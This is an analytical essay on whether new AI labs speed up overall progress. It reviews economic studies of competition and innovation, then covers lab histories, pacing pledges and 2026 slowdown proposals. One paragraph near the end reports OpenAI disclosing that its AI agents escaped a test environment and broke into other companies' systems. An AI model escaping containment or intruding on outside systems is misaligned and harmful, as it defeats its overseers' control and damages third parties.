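In *Questions about statistical claims in paper from recent Nobel prize winners* (2025), the statistician Andrew Gelman objected that the data points published by Aghion and colleagues seemed to rise and level off. He suggested that the falling part of their curve might come from the type of equation they fitted, a quadratic, which cannot level off without eventually coming down. One of Gelman's readers showed the problem by fitting a quadratic to the logarithms of the numbers from 1 to 100. The fitted curve peaked at about 82, even though logarithms never stop rising.

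Gelman then obtained the data and, in *Reanalysis of that Nobel prizewinning study of patents and innovation* (2025), fitted a more flexible curve made of two straight lines joined by a smooth bend. The second line could slope up, slope down or stay flat, and it sloped down in all 4,000 of his simulated estimates. The published graph had looked wrong partly because it showed the data without adjusting for differences between industries.

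The inverted U therefore does not depend on the quadratic, but Gelman (2025) notes in a later summary, *Reconsidering of "Competition and Innovation"*, that it does depend on assuming that all 17 industries follow a curve of the same shape. He also still doubts that patents and profit margins are good measures of innovation and competition.

In October 1982, a new US court took over all appeals in patent cases. Firms then applied for more patents, and the patent office granted a larger share of applications. The change also affects the British data, which count US patents. When Correa splits the data at the end of 1982, more competition is associated with more patents before the split but has no detectable effect afterwards. *Innovation and competition* (2012), the published version of this work, reaches the same conclusion.

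The other problem is that the 36 variables may not separate cause from effect. A reform can do so only if it influences patents solely through competition. Privatization may not meet this condition, because governments privatize firms partly to make them more efficient, which could change how much they invent. The full set of variables failed Correa's test of this condition. When Correa used nine that passed, the effect of competition became negative over almost the entire range of the data.

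The negative result is weak evidence. Correa picked the nine variables that were least related to the unexplained part of patenting and then used that same relationship to test them, so they were likely to pass. Correa also warns that the variables do not predict competition very well.

### American industries

The United States has many more listed companies, but studies of them also disagree. Hashmi's 2011 working paper covers 7,789 American manufacturers in 116 industries between 1976 and 2001. It used measures of foreign competition to separate cause from effect and found that more competition led to more innovation. The published version, *Competition and Innovation: The Inverted-U Relationship Revisited* (Hashmi 2013), used exchange rates instead and found that competition slightly reduced innovation.

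Hashmi's explanation changed along with the result. In Aghion's model, competition encourages innovation most when firms are level in technology. Hashmi therefore suggested in the working paper that American firms were closer together than British firms, and in the published version that they were further apart. In the working paper's data, the average technology gap was the same in both countries.

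Correa and Ornaghi (2014), in *Competition & Innovation*, found faster technological progress in more competitive American industries, whether they measured it by patents or productivity. In an earlier version in Correa's thesis, a fall in the average margin from 7% to 6% goes with about 3% more patents in a simple comparison, and about 12% more after a correction for reverse causation.

That correction relies on imports and advertising, but advertising hardly predicted competition, so the correction depends almost entirely on imports. If imports affect invention other than through competition, for example by bringing in better components, the 12% is wrong. The thesis also describes a positive relationship between competition and productivity, but its estimates imply that tougher competition slightly reduces productivity in a typical industry, because estimated productivity peaks at a margin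 of 19% and the average margin was 11%.

| Analysis | Data | Outside influences on competition | Effect of more competition on patents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aghion and colleagues | British, 1973–1994 | Reforms and foreign statistics | Inverted U |
| Gelman | Same | None | Inverted U, if all industries share one shape |
| Correa, split at 1982 | Same | Reforms and foreign statistics | Positive before, none after |
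| Correa, nine variables | Same | Some reforms and foreign exports | Negative |
| Hashmi, working paper | American, 1976–2001 | Foreign competition | Positive |
| Hashmi, published version | American | Exchange rates | Mildly negative |
| Correa and Ornaghi | American | Imports and advertising in the thesis version | Positive |

Even the average level of competition depends on how researchers calculate it. The average American margin is 24% in Hashmi's working paper and 7% in Correa's thesis, although both use the same database of company accounts for overlapping periods. We would therefore learn very little by finding a frontier lab's margin and reading its likely response off one of these curves.

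Many older studies ignore differences between kinds of innovation, which Gilbert considers one reason their results conflict. In his survey, he finds moderate support for the view that large firms gain more from cheaper production methods, because they can use them on more output. For new products, he finds little evidence that monopoly helps and some evidence that competition does. New AI models are mainly new products, so this evidence favors competition, but it does not show how much a fifth or sixth lab would add.

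### Imports and foreign entrants

Imports give researchers a large change in competition from outside the industry they are studying. Nicholas Bloom, Mirko Draca and John Van Reenen examined how Chinese imports affected European firms in *Trade Induced Technical Change?* (2016). Part of their evidence comes from textiles and clothing, where Europe removed import quotas after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. Quotas had been much tighter on some products than on others, and European makers of the most restricted products faced a larger increase in competition when the quotas ended.

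Hashmi's working paper summarizes an early version of a study by Bloom and colleagues, which covered half a million firms in twelve countries from 1996 to 2007. Bloom and colleagues found that Chinese competition led the firms to do more research, apply for more patents, use more information technology and become more productive. Hashmi also cites a survey of more than 11,500 firms in 27 emerging markets, in which Yuriy Gorodnichenko and colleagues found that pressure from foreign competitors encouraged innovation.

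David Autor and colleagues found the opposite for the United States in *Foreign Competition and Domestic Innovation* (2020). American firms produced fewer patents in industries that faced a larger increase in Chinese imports, and the fall was greater among firms that were initially less profitable. To avoid confusing the effect of imports with changes in American demand, they used China's exports to other rich countries to predict its exports to the United States.

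Both results can fit the trade-off behind Aghion's model, depending on whether imports reduce a firm's profits by more when it innovates or when it doesn't. Suppose a clothing firm earns 10 from plain shirts and could earn 15 from shirts made of a new fabric. If imports reduce these profits to 2 and 12, the gain from innovating rises from 5 to 10. If imports instead reduce the profits to 2 and 5, the gain falls from 5 to 3.

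Neither study measures the effect of one more rival, because many Chinese exporters entered at the same time. The exporters also competed largely on price, so their entry more closely resembles a wave of cheap AI models than a new lab at the frontier.

Another study of Britain, *The Effects of Entry on Incumbent Innovation and Productivity* (Aghion, Blundell and colleagues, 2009), measures entry itself. It follows established firms after foreign companies opened new plants in their industries, and uses policy reforms to account for the possibility that foreign companies chose industries that were already improving. Entry led established firms to innovate more and raise productivity faster in industries close to the world's technological frontier, but discouraged innovation in industries far behind it.

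A firm near the frontier can hope to keep its customers by improving its product before the entrant takes them, while a firm far behind may expect to lose them even if it improves. The strongest competitors in programming contests differed from weaker ones in a similar way.

The study of British entry still does not provide a response ratio. It shows how existing firms reacted, but not how much research the entrants added. It also measures the amount of foreign entry into an industry, so it does not give the effect of going from, say, four firms to five.

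### Intel and AMD

Studies of a single industry can avoid some of these problems, though some do not track changes in the number of firms. *Competition and Innovation in Automobile Markets*, for example, follows nine established carmakers in the American market from 1969 to 2012. It finds that they patented more when the market as a whole became more competitive, but also that a carmaker patented more when its own market share grew. Because it follows the same nine companies throughout, it measures the strength of competition, not the effect of adding a tenth company.

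*Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?* (Goettler and Gordon, 2011) studies the market for personal computer processors over the 48 quarters from 1993 to 2004, when Intel and AMD sold 95% of these chips. It measures innovation by how fast each company's chips ran standard tests, so it does not rely on patent data. Performance doubled about every seven quarters, but in more than a fifth of quarters the best chips did not improve.

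Goettler and Gordon could not observe Intel without AMD, so they built a model of the industry. Each quarter in the model, both companies set a price and decide how much to spend on research, and consumers decide whether to buy a new computer or keep their old one. More research makes an improvement more likely, and improving is easier for a company that is behind. Goettler and Gordon chose values for consumers' tastes and the companies' research abilities that made the model's prices, market shares and rates of progress match the real ones, and then removed AMD from the model.

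In this model, the quality of processors would improve 4.2% faster without AMD. At that pace, performance would double almost four weeks sooner than it did. AMD's presence slows Intel down by more than AMD itself contributes, so AMD's response ratio is negative. Without AMD, consumers would still be $12 billion a year worse off, even after allowing for the better chips, because Intel's prices would rise by 50%.

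Intel would keep innovating without a rival because it competes with the chips it has already sold. Processors don't wear out, and in 2004, 82% of computer purchases replaced an older machine. If Intel stopped improving its chips, those customers would have little reason to buy another. Without AMD, Intel could also charge more for each upgrade, so it would have more to gain from making upgrades attractive.

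But two firms would innovate faster than a monopoly if enough people were buying their first computer, because Intel would then depend less on upgrades. Two firms are also faster when customers care a lot about quality and little about price, or when a moderate amount of knowledge passes from the leader to the laggard. A monopoly is faster when there are no such spillovers or very large ones. Goettler and Gordon also find that the effect of competition reverses if they ignore the durability of chips.

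AI labs are closer to the conditions in which a rival speeds up progress. Most of their customers pay for access by the month or by the amount they use, and own nothing that competes with the next model. A lab without rivals could therefore stop improving its model and keep collecting those payments. If Intel stopped improving its chips, it would soon run out of people to sell to. AI companies are also still gaining many first-time customers.

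A rival's effect on innovation also depends on how strong the rival is. Intel had allegedly rewarded computer makers for not using AMD's chips, so Goettler and Gordon simulated what would happen if AMD could not reach part of the market. In their model, innovation was fastest when AMD was shut out of half the market, faster than when AMD could compete for all of it or none of it.

The study directly changes the number of firms, but only in a model. It also removes one of two firms, so its 4.2% figure is not a good estimate of the effect of losing one of five AI labs.

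### Disk drives

The hard disk drive industry has had more firms, many of which entered, merged or left. *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma* (2017) by Mitsuru Igami covers 1981 to 1998, when the industry moved from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch drives. New firms adopted the smaller drives faster than established ones. Igami built a model that reproduced the firms' decisions, then removed their motives one at a time to see how much each mattered.

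The established firms could innovate more cheaply than the new ones, and they had good reason to move first. But the smaller drives would take customers from the established firms' existing products. This replacement effect, which Arrow described, accounted for at least 57% of the difference in innovation between established and new firms. An entrant may therefore speed up an industry by introducing a technology that established firms would rather delay, even if its entry doesn't make those firms work harder.

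A follower may also try harder than the leader. *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race* (Josh Lerner, 1997) found that disk drive firms behind the leader in storage density were the most likely to innovate. Grossman and Shapiro's model predicts the reverse. Lerner's study compares firms at different positions in the race, so it does not show the effect of adding a firm.

Igami and Kosuke Uetake come closest to varying the number of rivals one at a time. Their *Mergers, Innovation, and Entry-Exit Dynamics* (2020) covers 1996 to 2016, when the number of disk drive makers fell from about a dozen to three. In their model, firms decide whether to invest in better technology, buy a rival or leave, and they take into account how the industry may change as a result. Igami and Uetake estimated the costs of these choices from what the firms did, then simulated other merger policies.

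They found that innovation rises with the number of firms when there are few of them and then levels off. The relationship varies over time and with how productive the firms are. Their simulations suggest that authorities are about right to allow mergers until three firms are left and block them after that. A stricter rule would preserve more competition, but it would also make the industry less attractive, because firms invest or stay in a declining business partly in the hope of being bought.

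This question matters for merger policy. Gilbert reports that US authorities challenged 109 mergers between 2000 and 2003 and cited harm to innovation in 41 of them.

A plateau would mean that losing one of three frontier AI labs matters more for innovation than losing one of six. But the number of disk drive makers mostly fell over those twenty years, while the technology matured and demand changed. Igami and Uetake never observed six firms and three firms under the same conditions, so they rely on their model to separate the effect of the number of firms from everything else that changed.

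### Do drug companies race at all?

Iain Cockburn and Rebecca Henderson tested a more basic assumption in *Racing to Invest?* (1994), using internal records of individual research programs from ten large pharmaceutical companies. If the companies were racing, each should have changed its spending on a type of drug when its rivals changed theirs.

Rivals' spending tends to move together, but not necessarily because they are racing. A discovery about the causes of heart disease, for example, can make heart drugs a more promising investment for all of them. Once Cockburn and Henderson allowed for such shared influences, they found only a weak relationship between one company's investment and its rivals' investment.

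They did find evidence of spillovers, in that a company's research tended to be more productive in fields where its rivals had been successful. If rivals hardly change their budgets and companies benefit from each other's discoveries, one more competitor would add at least its own research to the total, which implies a response ratio of 1 or a little more.

The study measures how companies reacted to rivals' spending and results, not to a change in the number of rivals. Its ten companies were large and well established, and a company that has already hired specialists for a long research program may be slow to react to any rival. AI labs release models several times a year and may react faster, at least when their existing chip orders allow it.

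### Priority in science

In science, the prize for coming first is mostly recognition. Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein studied races between biologists to work out the three-dimensional structures of proteins. The biologists deposit their results in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which records when a team collected its data and when it submitted a structure. The archive also includes objective measures of each structure's accuracy, so researchers can measure speed and quality separately.

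The loser of a scientific race gets more of the reward than the simplest patent race models assume. In *Scooped!* (2025), Hill and Stein compare teams that were working on the same protein at the same time. The team that came second was only slightly less likely to publish, and its paper received about 20% fewer citations.

The risk of losing can still be a reason to hurry. Suppose that another month of work would raise a paper's value by 1%, but that the value would fall by 20% if a rival finished first. Waiting is worthwhile only if the chance of a rival finishing that month is below 5%. If each rival has a 2% chance of finishing in a given month, a team with two rivals should wait, but adding a third rival would make it better to submit.

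Hill and Stein's *Race to the Bottom* (2025) tests this idea with research on protein structures. They used what scientists already knew about each protein to predict how important its structure would be. Proteins they predicted to be more important attracted more competition, and teams finished those structures faster but less accurately. Among proteins of similar difficulty, the most important therefore tended to get the least accurate structures.

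Important proteins might also be harder to study, which would lower quality without any race. To check this, Hill and Stein looked at scientists in large public programs whose job was to determine many structures and who had less to gain from publishing first. The link between a protein's importance and lower quality was weaker for these scientists, which suggests that competition caused at least part of the haste and the loss of quality.

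The study includes data on rival teams, but the number of teams changes with the importance of the protein, so the effect of a third rival can't be separated from the effect of a more valuable prize. The study also measures how quickly teams finish a structure once they have the data, which may not be how quickly researchers in the field learn something reliable. If another team has to redo a poor structure, some of the time saved by racing is lost.

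## What happened when new AI labs entered, and what the labs say

Nobody has estimated a response ratio for AI labs from data. But emails, court records and press reports show how established companies reacted to some new labs, and the labs' leaders have often said how they expect rivals to behave. The clearest reactions came when a newcomer caught up or won over the public, sometimes years after it entered.

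### OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in December 2015, partly as a counterweight to Google, which had bought the AI lab DeepMind the year before. In May 2015, Sam Altman had written to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that "if it's going to happen anyway", it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The email became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Altman did not discuss whether another lab would make AI arrive sooner.

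OpenAI's backers pledged $1 billion, but the nonprofit eventually received only about $130 million in donations. At first, it mostly hired people away from other labs, which raised researchers' pay before OpenAI had produced any research. Its research director, Ilya Sutskever, came from Google, and OpenAI's tax return shows it paid him more than $1.9 million in 2016. On the day of the launch, Altman told Musk in another email that DeepMind was about to make OpenAI's staff "massive counteroffers", and proposed raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year.

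OpenAI also built on Google's work, basing its GPT models on the transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. OpenAI then showed how much more capable such models became with more data and computing power, which attracted new money. In June 2019, Microsoft's technology chief, Kevin Scott, emailed his bosses that Microsoft was "multiple years behind the competition" in the scale of its machine learning. The email, which came out in the US government's antitrust case against Google, shows that he was worried mainly about Google. In July 2019, Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI. Without OpenAI, Microsoft might have spent the money on its own research, so it isn't clear how much of it was new to the field.

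Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Several had worked on GPT-3, OpenAI's most advanced language model at the time, so Anthropic's entry moved experienced people from one lab to another. Anthropic raised $124 million in its first funding round and had a version of its chatbot, Claude, by the spring of 2022. The company later wrote that it had used Claude for safety research instead of releasing it.

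Anthropic may have hurried OpenAI even while holding back its own chatbot. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in The Atlantic in 2023 that OpenAI's staff were preparing to release GPT-4 when they heard rumors of an Anthropic chatbot. OpenAI's leaders then decided to launch their own chatbot, ChatGPT, within weeks, using a model they already had. If the report is right, OpenAI released ChatGPT sooner because of what it thought Anthropic was about to do, but the rumor didn't speed up the research behind it.

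### ChatGPT and Google's response

OpenAI was almost seven years old when it released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. The New York Times reported that Google's managers declared a "code red" within weeks, and that Google planned to speed up its reviews of whether new products were fair and ethical. Google announced its chatbot Bard in February 2023 and opened it to the public in March. In April, it merged its two main AI labs, Google Brain and DeepMind.

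Much of this response consisted of Google accepting more risk and releasing chatbots it already had but had chosen not to release widely. ChatGPT took attention from Google but little money. Revenue at Google's parent company, Alphabet, still rose by 9% in 2023. Google was reacting to what it might lose, and it could easily afford more research. The merger also removed a separate lab, so the number of frontier labs did not rise by one for each entrant.

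The timing fits Grossman and Shapiro's model of staged races, in which a follower has its largest effect when it catches up. Comparing Google's behavior just before and just after OpenAI's founding would miss most of the response.

### xAI and DeepSeek

In March 2023, Elon Musk signed an open letter asking labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. In July, he announced his own lab, xAI, with researchers from DeepMind, OpenAI and other companies. xAI brought a great deal of new money and computing power. In 2024, it installed 100,000 Nvidia chips in a Memphis data center in 122 days. According to emails that CNBC obtained, Musk told Nvidia to send X and xAI thousands of chips reserved for his car company, Tesla, so some of xAI's chips did not come at the expense of other labs.

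The Information reported in 2024 that Altman had told Microsoft he was concerned that xAI would soon have more computing power than OpenAI. In January 2025, OpenAI announced Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on data centers. Competition from xAI may have made OpenAI more eager to build, but it can't be the origin of the plan, because The Information had described an earlier plan with the same name in March 2024, before xAI began building in Memphis.

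The Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 on January 20, 2025. The company let anyone download the model and published the training method, so other labs could learn from it immediately. DeepSeek estimated that the final training run for V3, the model underlying R1, cost about $5.6 million, not counting earlier research. A week after R1's release, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day, as investors feared that AI companies would need fewer chips.

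Altman wrote that it was "legit invigorating to have a new competitor" and that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". If he meant this, R1 had a response ratio above 1, at least for releases. OpenAI released a new reasoning model, o3-mini, 11 days after R1. But Altman had already said in December that it would come out around the end of January, so its release is not evidence that OpenAI sped up.

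### The newest labs

The labs founded since then have so far done more to compete for researchers than to improve on the best existing models. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, founded Thinking Machines in early 2025 and raised $2 billion that summer. Its first product was a tool for customizing existing models. In January 2026, two of its co-founders returned to OpenAI. Trying to catch up, Meta offered OpenAI's researchers very large pay packages in 2025, and OpenAI's research chief told staff that the company was reconsidering its own pay.

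Many more companies have entered than have reached the frontier. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI models, counts only four substantial providers of closed models, which customers can use but not download. Far more companies offer open-weight models, which anyone can download.

Moonshot, a Beijing start-up, is one of the strongest companies in that market. In July 2026, it introduced Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Analysts quoted in *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) thought the model could narrow the gap with the United States within "weeks".

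American labs responded partly by trying to make copying harder. They accuse Chinese companies of distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. Willison (2026) reports that Amodei called that summer for "a crack down on industrial-scale distillation operations". According to a Chinese commentary, *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026), Anthropic had also strengthened its technical defenses. Moonshot attributes K3's gains to its own design, and 佘 notes that the company still released a better model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October.

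Leaders can reduce copying when a follower gets close, which slows the follower without speeding up anyone else. The spillover models in earlier sections omit this effect because they hold the amount of copying fixed.

Established labs also react strongly to one another. Qi (2026) recounts in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* that Altman declared a "Code Red" at OpenAI in December 2025 after Google's Gemini beat ChatGPT on important benchmarks. OpenAI moved resources away from other planned products. No new company was involved, and the roles were reversed from 2022, when Google was reacting to OpenAI.

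### Has progress sped up?

If new competitors make the whole field faster, progress should accelerate as they arrive. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In December 2025, the group found that the best score on the index rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and by about 15 points a year after that.

The change came nine months after Musk announced xAI, but also while chip purchases were rising steeply and shortly before labs began releasing models trained to reason at length before answering. No comparable jump followed the arrival of DeepSeek and many smaller labs. Epoch's September 2026 estimate for the previous two years was still about 14 points a year. Amodei wrote that month that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer. He attributed this mainly to AI's growing ability to build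 the next generation of AI, not to a new rival.

Releases have become more frequent too. OpenAI took 33 months to go from GPT-3 to GPT-4, then 29 months to reach GPT-5 and another 13 to reach GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September 2026. But these intervals depend on what the company decides to call a new generation. OpenAI released several important models between GPT-4 and GPT-5, including its first reasoning models.

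Competition can also lead firms to release AI systems earlier without speeding up research. In Qi's model, two firms each steadily improve an AI system, and the first to release gets a larger share of the market. Suppose a system closes 63% of the remaining distance to its best possible quality each year, the discount rate is 10% and the first firm to release gets 60% of the market. A firm without a rival would release its system after 29 months, at 91% of its best possible quality. With a rival, the first release would come in less than nine months, according to Qi's equation, at 51% of the best possible quality.

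Capital spending is closer to a measure of effort. The table gives the figures that Alphabet and Meta report in their accounts.

| Year | Alphabet, billions of dollars | Meta, billions of dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 31 | 32 |
| 2023 | 32 | 28 |
| 2024 | 53 | 39 |
| 2025 | 91 | 72 |

In 2023, the year of Google's "code red", Alphabet's spending hardly rose and Meta's fell. The large increases came later. One would expect this delay if companies can change a release date in weeks but need a year or more to buy chips and build data centers. The increases may also be a response to the customer demand for AI that ChatGPT revealed. Both companies also use data centers for other things, such as advertising and video.

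### How far behind the followers are

If the second-best lab is only a few months behind the best, losing the best one might not delay progress by much. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Amodei's estimate that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart".

How far open-weight models lag behind closed ones is easier to measure. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counts the days from when a public closed model first scored at least as well as a given open-weight model to when that open-weight model became available for download. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind in 2025. In 2026, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind. By December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag had grown to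 93 days because 29 days had passed without a better open-weight model.

On Epoch AI's index, open-weight models have been an average of four months, or about 8 points, behind since January 2026. Epoch AI had earlier found a gap of three months, or about 7 points. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public tests, but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. Followers that have trained for the public tests may therefore look closer than they are.

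The gap has not closed steadily either. In *Prediction*, Dborin forecast a frontier open-weight model for December 3, 2026, based on how quickly open models had been catching up. Raschka found a gap of 93 days on that date.

A short distance between labs is not enough to estimate the response ratio. Suppose the leading lab is three months ahead of the next one and shuts down. If the next lab keeps its pace, a capability the leader would have reached in 24 months arrives in 27, a delay of three months. If the next lab was hurrying to catch up and now slows by 10%, the capability arrives in 30 months, a delay of six months. If the next lab takes over the leader's staff and chips and becomes 10% faster, the capability arrives in about 24 and a half months, a delay of about two weeks.

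Followers may also learn from the leader's models, or get funding because the leader has shown what is possible, in which case its departure would slow them too. A constant gap between leader and follower might therefore mean that each would have made the same progress alone, or that the leader is speeding up the follower.

### What better data would look like

The effect of a new lab is hard to isolate because nobody can observe how AI research would have gone since 2021 without Anthropic, or since 2023 without xAI. Labs also do not enter at random. The same advances that made AI more promising attracted new companies, brought in more investment and gave existing labs reasons to work faster. Cockburn and Henderson faced the same problem in pharmaceutical research, but they could at least use companies' internal records.

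Researchers would need similar records from AI labs, showing how much computing power and how many people each lab assigned to frontier research each month, and when each model finished training. Release dates are not enough, because a lab can hold back a finished model or rush out an old one. They would also need events that suddenly strengthened or weakened one lab for reasons unrelated to the technology, to see how the others responded.

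In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of at least two companies, including Hugging Face. Altman said this had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). But the incident also affected other labs directly. Amodei wrote that every frontier company should act as if it had happened to them. If rivals slowed down, it would be hard to tell whether they did so because OpenAI had paused or because the incident had frightened them.

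Another possible test is Anthropic's decision to postpone the main training of its next models from November 2026 to January 2027. Constantin reports that no safety or security incident caused the delay. But the delay is only six weeks, so if rivals changed their pace by 10% during it, they would gain or lose about four days, too little to detect from release dates. The outside evaluators whom Amodei wants to place inside labs could collect better data if the labs let them record how much computing power goes into research.

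### Anthropic's reason for building frontier models

Without such data, the labs' own beliefs are of some interest, partly because a lab's response depends on what it expects others to do. Anthropic has given the fullest account. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that the company set out to make AI less risky than it would be if Anthropic didn't exist. It planned to develop safety methods that others could adopt, and expected its good practices to attract employees and customers, which would press rivals to follow. He asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices made them choose it, and says that those companies then usually become much more interested in the practice.

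He calls this a "Race to the Top" and says that it works best for a company in the lead. But he concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field", an unusually direct statement that one lab's presence speeds up overall progress. This is consistent with his earlier claim that others would build powerful AI "nearly as fast" only if the acceleration is small. If Anthropic does a large share of the field's research, that claim also requires rivals to replace most of it after the company left.

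Critics have long argued that Anthropic speeds up the race it warns about. When it released Claude 3 in March 2024 and reported better results than GPT-4's, some complained that it had led people to believe it would not push the frontier forward. These critics are in effect claiming a ratio well above 0, and the account of ChatGPT's hurried launch suggests that the ratio was once above 1 for a product release. Amodei's defense could hold even if the ratio is high. Anthropic could speed up AI and still reduce the danger if its influence on other companies' safety practices outweighed the lost time, though nobody has measured that influence either.

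Anthropic has an interest in the conclusion that it should continue. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) pointed out in September that the company was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A leader gains from any rule that keeps companies in their current order. Amodei's argument may still be right, but he is not a neutral judge of how little his own company affects the speed of AI research.

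In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a promise to pause training or delay releases whenever its safety measures fell behind its models' capabilities. Qi quotes Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, as saying that stopping alone "wouldn't actually help anyone" if rivals kept advancing. If he meant that stopping wouldn't slow the whole field, this implies a ratio of 0, which would require rivals to speed up enough to replace Anthropic's research. But he may have meant that stopping wouldn't reduce the danger. If the most advanced lab creates most of the danger, a pause by one of several equally advanced labs might protect nobody, even though total research falls.

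### Promises to stop if others do

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Fudenberg and Koh recount that he answered "I think so" and that Amodei agreed a joint pause would be better for the world. Amodei added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

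These answers mean that each lab's pace depends on what the others do, but they do not imply a ratio above 1 for a single lab. A company that will pause only when all its rivals pause has no reason to react when one of them leaves. If five labs all took this position, the first to leave would remove only its own research, which gives a ratio of 1, while an agreement among all five could stop the field. It is also easy to promise to join a pause that nobody expects to happen, and a common pause would leave both companies near the front.

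OpenAI made a more specific promise in its 2018 charter. If a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

If OpenAI simply stopped and nobody else reacted, an equally productive newcomer that met the condition would have a ratio of 0. The ratio would be higher if OpenAI also gave the newcomer its computing power. In the earlier square-root example, four labs with 25 units each have a combined rate of 20. If a fifth lab arrives with another 25 units and one of the four gives it everything, their combined 50 units give a rate of about 7.1. The total rises to about 22.1, and the ratio is 0.4.

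The charter leaves OpenAI to judge which projects share its values, which are careful enough and which are close enough to success. So far, the promise has not led OpenAI to stop competing. In September 2026, it released two new models within weeks of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) describes a memo in which Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman propose shared limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to humans. Labs would have to prove that their safeguards work before crossing each threshold.

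### The employees' letter

*Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter by employees of AI companies, came out on July 28, 2026. It had 1,134 signatures on the first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and Willison later counted 1,324. The signers included Amodei and employees of newer labs such as Thinking Machines and the London-based Inherent Laboratories. The signers ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political means to slow automated AI development.

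The open letter from frontier lab employees does not yet ask anyone to slow down. thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes its explanation that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". This claim concerns how slowing down would hurt the lab that did it. It is compatible with almost any response ratio, because a lab that slows alone could lose its customers even to rivals that do not work any faster.

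According to Axios, Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording, and the company endorsed it. A company that supports such a letter doesn't have to give anything up until all its rivals do. Many of the people who signed also own shares in their companies, so they too would lose less from a common slowdown than if only their own lab slowed down. But a wish by the leading labs to protect their position doesn't easily explain why people at newer labs supported the letter, since a general slowdown would leave those labs further behind the leaders.

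In a letter published by New York State Assembly (2026), the legislators who led the writing of three state AI laws made a stronger claim, that coordinated efforts to pace development are probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. That would be true if rivals replaced all the work one lab gave up. If they replaced little of it, one large lab could still gain some time by slowing down alone.

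### Amodei's speed limit

On September 12, 2026, Amodei called for the industry to slow down, and Musk, Altman and Hassabis all backed him within nine hours (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). David Sacks, a technology investor and former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He said a refusal would show that they only wanted rules that favored them. 佘 also noted that the companies calling for a slowdown kept releasing flagship models in September and October. Those releases are weak evidence of hypocrisy, because the labs had probably done most of the work before the calls.

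In November, Amodei proposed a law that would, among other things, make labs wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. Anthropic itself adopted a 14-day wait. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the difference to pressure from investors and competitors. Acting alone, Anthropic accepts about a sixth to a quarter of the wait it would accept if every lab had to wait, which gives a rough idea of how much its pace depends on its rivals.

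Anthropic has also paused general releases of new frontier models until it has better protection against misuse. Constantin reports that the company is moving more than 100 technical employees to safety work, after moving dozens in the preceding months. These steps are costly, but investors did not seem alarmed. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic's shares, which had begun trading less than two weeks earlier, rose by about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement. Investors may have expected the delay to cost little, or the proposed law to help Anthropic.

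Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the companies they are supposed to restrain. He argued that large labs can easily pay for audits and risk assessments but small developers cannot. VandeHei and Allen note the usual reply that small models can be dangerous too, especially if anyone can download and alter them.

In the race with up-front costs, such rules could help the incumbents and slow the field at the same time. With a setup cost of 0.15, up to three firms can break even. If regulation raised the cost to 0.21, only two could. Each would earn more than twice as much as before, even after the higher cost, and the expected wait for the discovery would be 39% longer. Sacks could therefore be right about who profits and Amodei about the effect on speed.

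Amodei opposes a complete pause, mainly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. In September, he wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China. If Raschka's 93 days measured that lead, a six-week halt by every American lab would use up almost half of it. The lead is probably larger, because American labs' best models are not public. Amodei's limit also assumes that Chinese labs would keep their pace, which corresponds to a ratio of 1. If they rely on American models as heavily as Anthropic's complaints about distillation suggest, an American slowdown would slow them too, and the United States could pause for longer than the current gap before losing its lead.
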